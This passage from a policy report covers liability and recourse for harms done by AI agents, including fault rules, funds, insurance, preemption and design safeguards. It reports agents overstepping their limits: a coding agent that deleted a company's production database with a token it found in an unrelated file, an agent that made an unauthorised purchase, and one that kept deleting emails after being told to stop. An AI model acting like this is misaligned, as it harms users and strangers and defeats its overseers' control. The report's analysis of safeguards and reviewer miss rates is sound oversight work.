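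One reply is to limit strict liability to certain harms, as Ohm would. Another is to cap it, as American law has done for nuclear operators since 1957, while also requiring them to have insurance. But victims then bear the losses above the cap. If the cap is $1 billion and the losses come to $4 billion, each victim recovers a quarter of their losses unless the government adds something. The Future of Life Institute's thresholds instead set a minimum for liability.

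Critics also object that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. It does make both pay, but not the same amount. Take the earlier invented figures for a personal assistant, in which an approval check costs $11,000 per million tasks and reduces the losses from break-ins from $200,000 to $20,000:

| Per million tasks | Company with the check | Company without it |
|---|---|---|
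| Cost of the check | $11,000 | $0 |
| Compensation under negligence | $0 | $200,000 |
| Compensation under strict liability | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost under strict liability | $31,000 | $200,000 |

Under strict liability, the careless company pays more than six times as much as the careful one, so it still has a good reason to add the check. The main difference from negligence is that the company, not the strangers, bears the remaining $20,000. It can recover the money by charging customers two cents more per task. That seems fairer, since the customers benefit from the agent and the strangers don't.

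These figures apply only if every victim finds the company and wins. If only one in twenty does, a company without the check expects to pay $10,000, which is less than the check costs, so it has no financial reason to add the check under either rule. Strict liability should increase the number of successful claims, because victims have less to prove, but it doesn't help them find out whose agent harmed them.

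A third objection is that users might become careless if the developer always pays. Courts can deal with this by reducing a careless user's compensation, but in many US states the user can lose all of it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarizes the state rules. In four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% to blame gets nothing. Another ten states bar claimants who are at least half to blame, and 23 bar those who are more than half to blame. Twelve states always reduce the award in proportion to blame.

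If a court finds a user half to blame for a $700 loss, she gets $350 in 35 states and nothing in most of the others. Haykel gives the example of Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* reporter who logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account. The agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. A developer could argue that Fowler was partly to blame for giving it access.

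The objection hardly applies to strangers, who usually couldn't have done anything to prevent the harm. A reasonable law could therefore make companies strictly liable to strangers and keep shared-fault rules for claims by users.

### Changing who has to prove what

Lawmakers could also keep fault but make the defendant disprove it. Under one option in Haykel's report, a claimant would show that an agent's departure from published reliability methods or the industry's best practice caused their injury. The court would then presume the developer liable unless the developer showed that it had followed the applicable standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. This suits cases involving agents because the developer has most of the evidence. But the claimant still needs enough of a log to show the departure, and Haykel admits that clear industry standards don't yet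 exist.

The European Commission proposed something similar in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In many cases where the claimant had shown fault, courts would also have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive could have helped victims claim for purely financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed such claims. The new Product Liability Directive has its own presumptions, but it doesn't cover those harms.

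Another approach is to compensate victims without making them argue over which company was at fault. Under a 2018 British law, if a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer normally compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, a deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or a court can't reach it. The deployer can then claim the money back from the developer, but that right is worth very little if the developer is insolvent. The bill also counts people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so a hobbyist running a free model from a foreign company might be liable for the model's defects. Compulsory insurance would be a safer way to protect victims from insolvent developers.

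### Funds, insurance and immunity

Haykel calls no-fault compensation the "net" because it pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The United States already compensates vaccine injuries this way, through a fund paid for by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People injured by common vaccines generally have to apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. They must show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

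A fund for agents would work best for losses that are common and easy to check, such as unauthorised purchases. If one task in 100,000 caused a $600 loss, a levy of 0.6 cents per task would cover the losses, before administrative costs. The fund would work badly for defamation, where people disagree about both the harm and its value.

A fund could also compensate victims when nobody can find the agent's owner, which no liability rule can do. In the UK, motor insurers finance a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar scheme would suit people harmed by agents that anonymous hobbyists run at home. But the complaint about treating careful and careless companies alike is much more serious for a fund, since a flat levy charges them the same. The fund would need to charge companies with bad records more, or recover its payments from those at fault.

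Compulsory insurance has a similar advantage, because insurers can charge riskier companies more. The law would have to forbid the AI exclusions that insurers have begun to add, and insurers might refuse to cover agents whose risks they can't estimate. The requirement would also be hard to enforce against hobbyists. It would make the most sense for companies that sell or deploy agents with access to other people's money or systems.

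The "carrot" in Haykel's report is immunity from liability in return for safeguards. Two US proposals from 2025 take this approach, and neither would give victims a new right to sue. California's SB 813 would let private bodies certify developers that pass an audit, and certified developers would have a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act, which has not become law, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their AI. The developer would have to publish detailed documentation and would lose the protection if it was reckless.

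Immunity could still leave people better off if the audits prevented enough harm, but Haykel doubts they would. The auditing bodies would need developers as clients, so they might compete by being lenient, and an audit could be out of date within months. Less responsible companies could stay out. Under SB 813, a stranger injured by a certified developer's agent would also lose a claim in exchange for an audit they had no part in. If lawmakers offer immunity, they should at least combine it with a compensation fund, as the vaccine scheme does.

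### Could a federal law take away ordinary claims?

Some federal drafts would override state AI laws, which matters because most American injury claims depend on state law. In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, proposed stopping states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording should not affect ordinary negligence claims, since negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI. But a company might invoke it to challenge a statute written for AI, such as AB 316. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the pair introduced the draft's section on audits and transparency as a bill in July.

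A separate Senate draft would create a duty to design AI with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that the draft's negotiators had published no text, so it was too early to say whether injury claims would survive. Even if a federal law creates a duty of care, victims can't automatically sue a company that breaches it.

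The exact wording of any federal ban on state rules will matter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injury claims, so a man whose catheter burst during an operation could not sue its maker. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that a ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations did not block a claim over a death caused by an unguarded propeller.

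A federal law may block injury claims even if it has a clause preserving them. The car-safety law in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) had such a clause, but the court still rejected a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal rule that let manufacturers choose among safety devices. An AI company could make the same argument if federal rules let it choose among safeguards. The AI LEAD Act would be safer for victims because it expressly allows states to keep stronger protections.

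## Which design features of an agent make recourse possible?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to destroy the recent backups too. PocketOS had its data back by Monday without going to court, because the company that hosted the database recovered it. Victims often depend on this kind of luck, and some fairly ordinary design features would make them less dependent on it.

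In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an incident with Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential didn't work, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an API token it had found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

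Four design choices turned this into a disaster:

- The token worked across PocketOS's whole account with the hosting company, Railway.
- Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, with no confirmation.
- The backups PocketOS relied on were on the same volume as the data.
- The rule against destructive commands was only text for the model to read.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to pick. As he describes them, most limited where a token worked but not what it could do there, so a token for PocketOS's live website might still have been able to delete the live database.

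The rental firms were the first to be harmed, when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning and the firms had no record of them. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, which presumably made the recovery possible. The recovery could not undo the weekend's disruption, and any business the firms lost was purely financial harm to people who had no contract with Cursor or Railway.

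### Permissions that fit the task

With limited permissions, as with the delegation credential imagined for the gym agent, the system that receives a request refuses anything the permissions don't cover. Crane wants tokens limited by operation, environment and resource. A token that could only change domains would not have allowed the deletion, whatever the model did.

Limits on an agent's permissions mainly prevent harm, but they also help a victim afterwards. If an agent with permission to change only its user's bookings changes someone else's, the record shows that it exceeded its authority, and nobody has to argue about what a vague instruction meant.

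Permission limits can't prevent every harm. An agent allowed to delete its user's files can still delete the wrong ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than expected within their permitted workspace.

### Asking before acting

A confirmation step may prevent harm, and it creates a record of who agreed to what. IMDA's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regularly auditing whether this oversight still works, because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

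The evidence suggests that such audits would often find a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A separate classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

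Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and real users may be more careful than the testers, who weren't risking their own files. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

People do better with everyday actions described in plain language, though still not very well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision.

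Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the extras. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't perfectly random, but it gives little support to the idea that users will protect themselves if they can write their own rules.

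Part of the problem is that most approval prompts in live products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt didn't explain the command's effect in 31. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script.

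Even a clear prompt may leave out information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. For example, emailing a spreadsheet is fine unless the agent pasted a confidential list into it three steps earlier.

A better design would ask users for approval less often and explain more each time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. An agent could therefore present its plan once and ask again only before an irreversible step. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should make clear whether an action can be undone.

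Strangers have a further problem, because the user answers the confirmation prompt and may benefit from the harm. If Andrew Bird's agent had asked whether to cancel another gym member's reservation, he might have refused, though another user might have agreed. In that case the prompt would not have protected the member, but it would have shown that the user chose the cancellation, which makes a claim against that user much easier.

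### Time to undo

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses "rollbacks", which void or undo what an agent has done. A rollback needs a mechanism for reversing the act and a way for people to perform or request the reversal. One mechanism is to run the agent in software that can return to an earlier saved state. This works for files on one computer, but it can't recall an email that somebody has read.

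A simpler feature is a delay, in which the system accepts a request, schedules it for later and lets people cancel it in the meantime. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, and after the PocketOS incident Railway extended that delay to its API.

An undo period of length D is useful only if

N + R < D

where N is the time before the affected person finds out and R is the time it takes them to get the act stopped. Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. The displaced gym member may not have heard about the cancellation for months, if ever, and no practical delay would have covered that. The system therefore has to notify the person who stands to lose, as well as the user who gave the instruction.

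Some actions can't wait two days. A place in tonight's class is worthless tomorrow, and a delayed share sale may fetch a different price. A booking system could use a shorter delay when the class is about to start, but then fewer people will see the message in time.

### Someone to complain to

A stranger who misses the undo period needs to reach a person who can check the record and act on it. A contact address in the booking record would be enough to start. Staff who can pause the agent and ask for a reversal need to answer the messages sent there, because automatic replies alone are no more useful than having no address.

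Crane reached Railway's chief executive by posting on X, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Most victims don't have his audience or a contract with the company they are complaining to.

Complaint systems also attract false reports, some of which may come from other agents. Chan and colleagues ask whether reporting systems could require a "personhood credential", which would let people prove they are human. They also ask who should respond when an agent runs on somebody's own computer. For a hobbyist's agent, the website where it acted may be the only party that can realistically respond.

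Outsiders also need a way to stop an agent's action while somebody investigates. This power should be narrow, or a company could shut down a rival's sales agent by complaining about it. A sensible version would freeze the disputed booking or payment for about a day, leave the agent's other work alone, and let a person decide what to do next.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stronger measure, an independent registry that would tie each agent to at least one legal person. The paper argues that current technical protocols can show that an agent had authorisation but not who is legally responsible for it. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and revoking an agent's registered authority would work as a "legal kill switch". The scheme might be right for an agent that keeps breaking into servers, but it is excessive for a lost booking, and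 it needs many organisations and governments to cooperate.

### Money set aside

When reversal comes too late, the victim needs money. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) recommends insurance like Britain's for self-driving cars, which pays the victim first. A provider could also keep its own reserve and pay small claims from it under published rules, without requiring victims to prove carelessness.

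The difficult part of keeping a reserve for claims is deciding how much to hold. Suppose customers give a provider's agents a million tasks a month, one task in 20,000 harms a stranger, and the average claim is $40. The provider would normally pay 50 claims, or $2,000, a month. If a faulty update caused harm in one task in 100 for a day, it would add about 333 claims, worth more than $13,000. Copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way at the same time, so a reserve that covers only an average month would run out when many people needed it.

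The money should also sit in a separate trust, out of reach of the company's other creditors.

### What agents offered at the end of 2025

The most detailed survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), describes 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
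| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Documented isolation from the rest of the computer or network | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what tools can do | 8 |
| Confirmation before sensitive operations, such as editing files | 3 command-line agents |
| Confirmation only for high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 browser agents |
| Cryptographic signature on web requests | 1 |
| Undo, disputes by outsiders, money reserved for claims | Not surveyed |

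The most common control in the index is a stop button for the user, but four agents had no documented way to stop them. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. The index relies on public information and the researchers didn't test the agents, so a company may have safeguards it doesn't describe. Products have also changed since the index was compiled. Claude Code, for example, began using its automated check by default for most subscribers in August 2026.

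Staufer and colleagues also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied at all, and only four sent substantive comments. That isn't encouraging, though companies that ignore academics may still answer victims. Eighteen of the agents had a programme for reporting security flaws, so companies can run a channel for outsiders when they want the information.

### One cancelled booking, two outcomes

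Suppose Priya has paid $120 for the last place on Saturday's first-aid course. She needs the certificate to start a new job. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday a stranger asks his agent to get him onto the course, and the agent finds that the booking system lets it cancel other people's places.

If the agent and the booking system have none of these features, the cancellation takes effect immediately and the stranger gets the place. Priya finds out on Saturday at the door. The staff see "cancelled online" in the record and assume she did it herself. If she persuades them otherwise, they may offer her a free place on the next course, three weeks later. By then she has lost $1,500 in wages. The course company's terms may exclude that loss, and she doesn't know that an agent was involved. Even if she finds its user and claims negligence, courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial harm, so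 she will probably get only the free place.

With all the features in place, the agent has permission to change only its user's bookings, so the system should refuse the request to cancel Priya's place. If a fault lets the request through, the agent's software asks the user whether to cancel somebody else's place, but he may tap "yes" without reading. The booking system then schedules the cancellation for 9 a.m. on Wednesday and sends Priya a message with a link that lets her keep her place if she sees it in time.

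| Priya reads the message | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday lunchtime | Taps the link | Keeps her place |
| Thursday evening | Disputes the cancellation, which freezes the stranger's booking | A person checks the record, and she gets her place back on Friday |
| Saturday, at the door | Claims from the provider's reserve | Up to $500 within days, and a free place on the next course |

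In the first two cases, she doesn't need the stranger's name, a lawyer or proof of carelessness. In the last case, she is still $1,000 short and would have to sue for the rest, but she would already have the name of the agent's provider, a record of the approval and evidence that the agent exceeded its permission.

Recourse here depends mostly on the delay and the message to Priya, which are both features of the booking system. Railway's fix was also on the service's side. A service can protect its customers this way from every agent that uses it, including one a hobbyist built without safeguards.

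### Features the agent can't ignore

Any safeguard that depends on the model following instructions can fail, because the model may not follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. PocketOS's rules failed in the same way.

A second model that reviews the agent's actions is better, but it makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's own study, its check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Yan built a program that uses a model to work out what each tool does and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation of "never" rules, it allowed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

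Ordinary code enforces limits more firmly. If a credential can't delete data, the agent can't use it to delete data, however the model interprets its task. But the PocketOS agent found a different credential, so an agent also has to run somewhere it can't search for others. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on the user's disk. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the products largely lacked this kind of enforcement. They relied on repeated permission prompts, and often the only alternative was an AI reviewer that users could barely control.

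Delays, complaint channels and reserves still work well when an agent disregards its instructions, as long as people or separate software run these safeguards. An undo button that the agent can press, or a complaints mailbox that it can empty, offers much less protection.

### Who has a reason to build them?

Each feature has drawbacks. Prompts and delays slow people down. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Notifying strangers can reveal what a user is doing, so the message to Priya should contain an agent identifier and not the user's name. A large AI company could easily afford a reserve of $13,000, but a volunteer who gives software away could not. Exempting volunteers would be reasonable, but people harmed by their agents would then depend for recourse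 on the services where those agents act.

Companies have good reasons to build the features their own customers want. Railway, for example, changed its API within days of a customer's angry public post. Agent providers have much less reason to help people like Priya, who don't pay them and rarely find out who the providers are.

Confirmation prompts are an exception, because they can protect the provider. Interface would place more responsibility on developers as agents become more autonomous, but it suggests that a prompt could shift responsibility back to a user who is able to intervene. This gives providers a reason to add prompts even if nobody reads them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so courts should be slow to treat a user's approval as proof that the user was in control.

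Liability could give developers some of the motivation they lack. Besides logging, Yao's proposed standard of care includes building agents that check their limits before acting. But this duty has little force if the people harmed can't sue over purely financial loss, or wouldn't sue over a loss as small as a $120 course.

Booking systems, banks and hosting companies have a better reason to act, because the person harmed is often their customer. They can add delays and notifications themselves, and they can refuse agents whose providers offer no reserve or human contact. A small gym can't negotiate such terms with OpenAI, but a company that supplies booking software to thousands of gyms might be able to.
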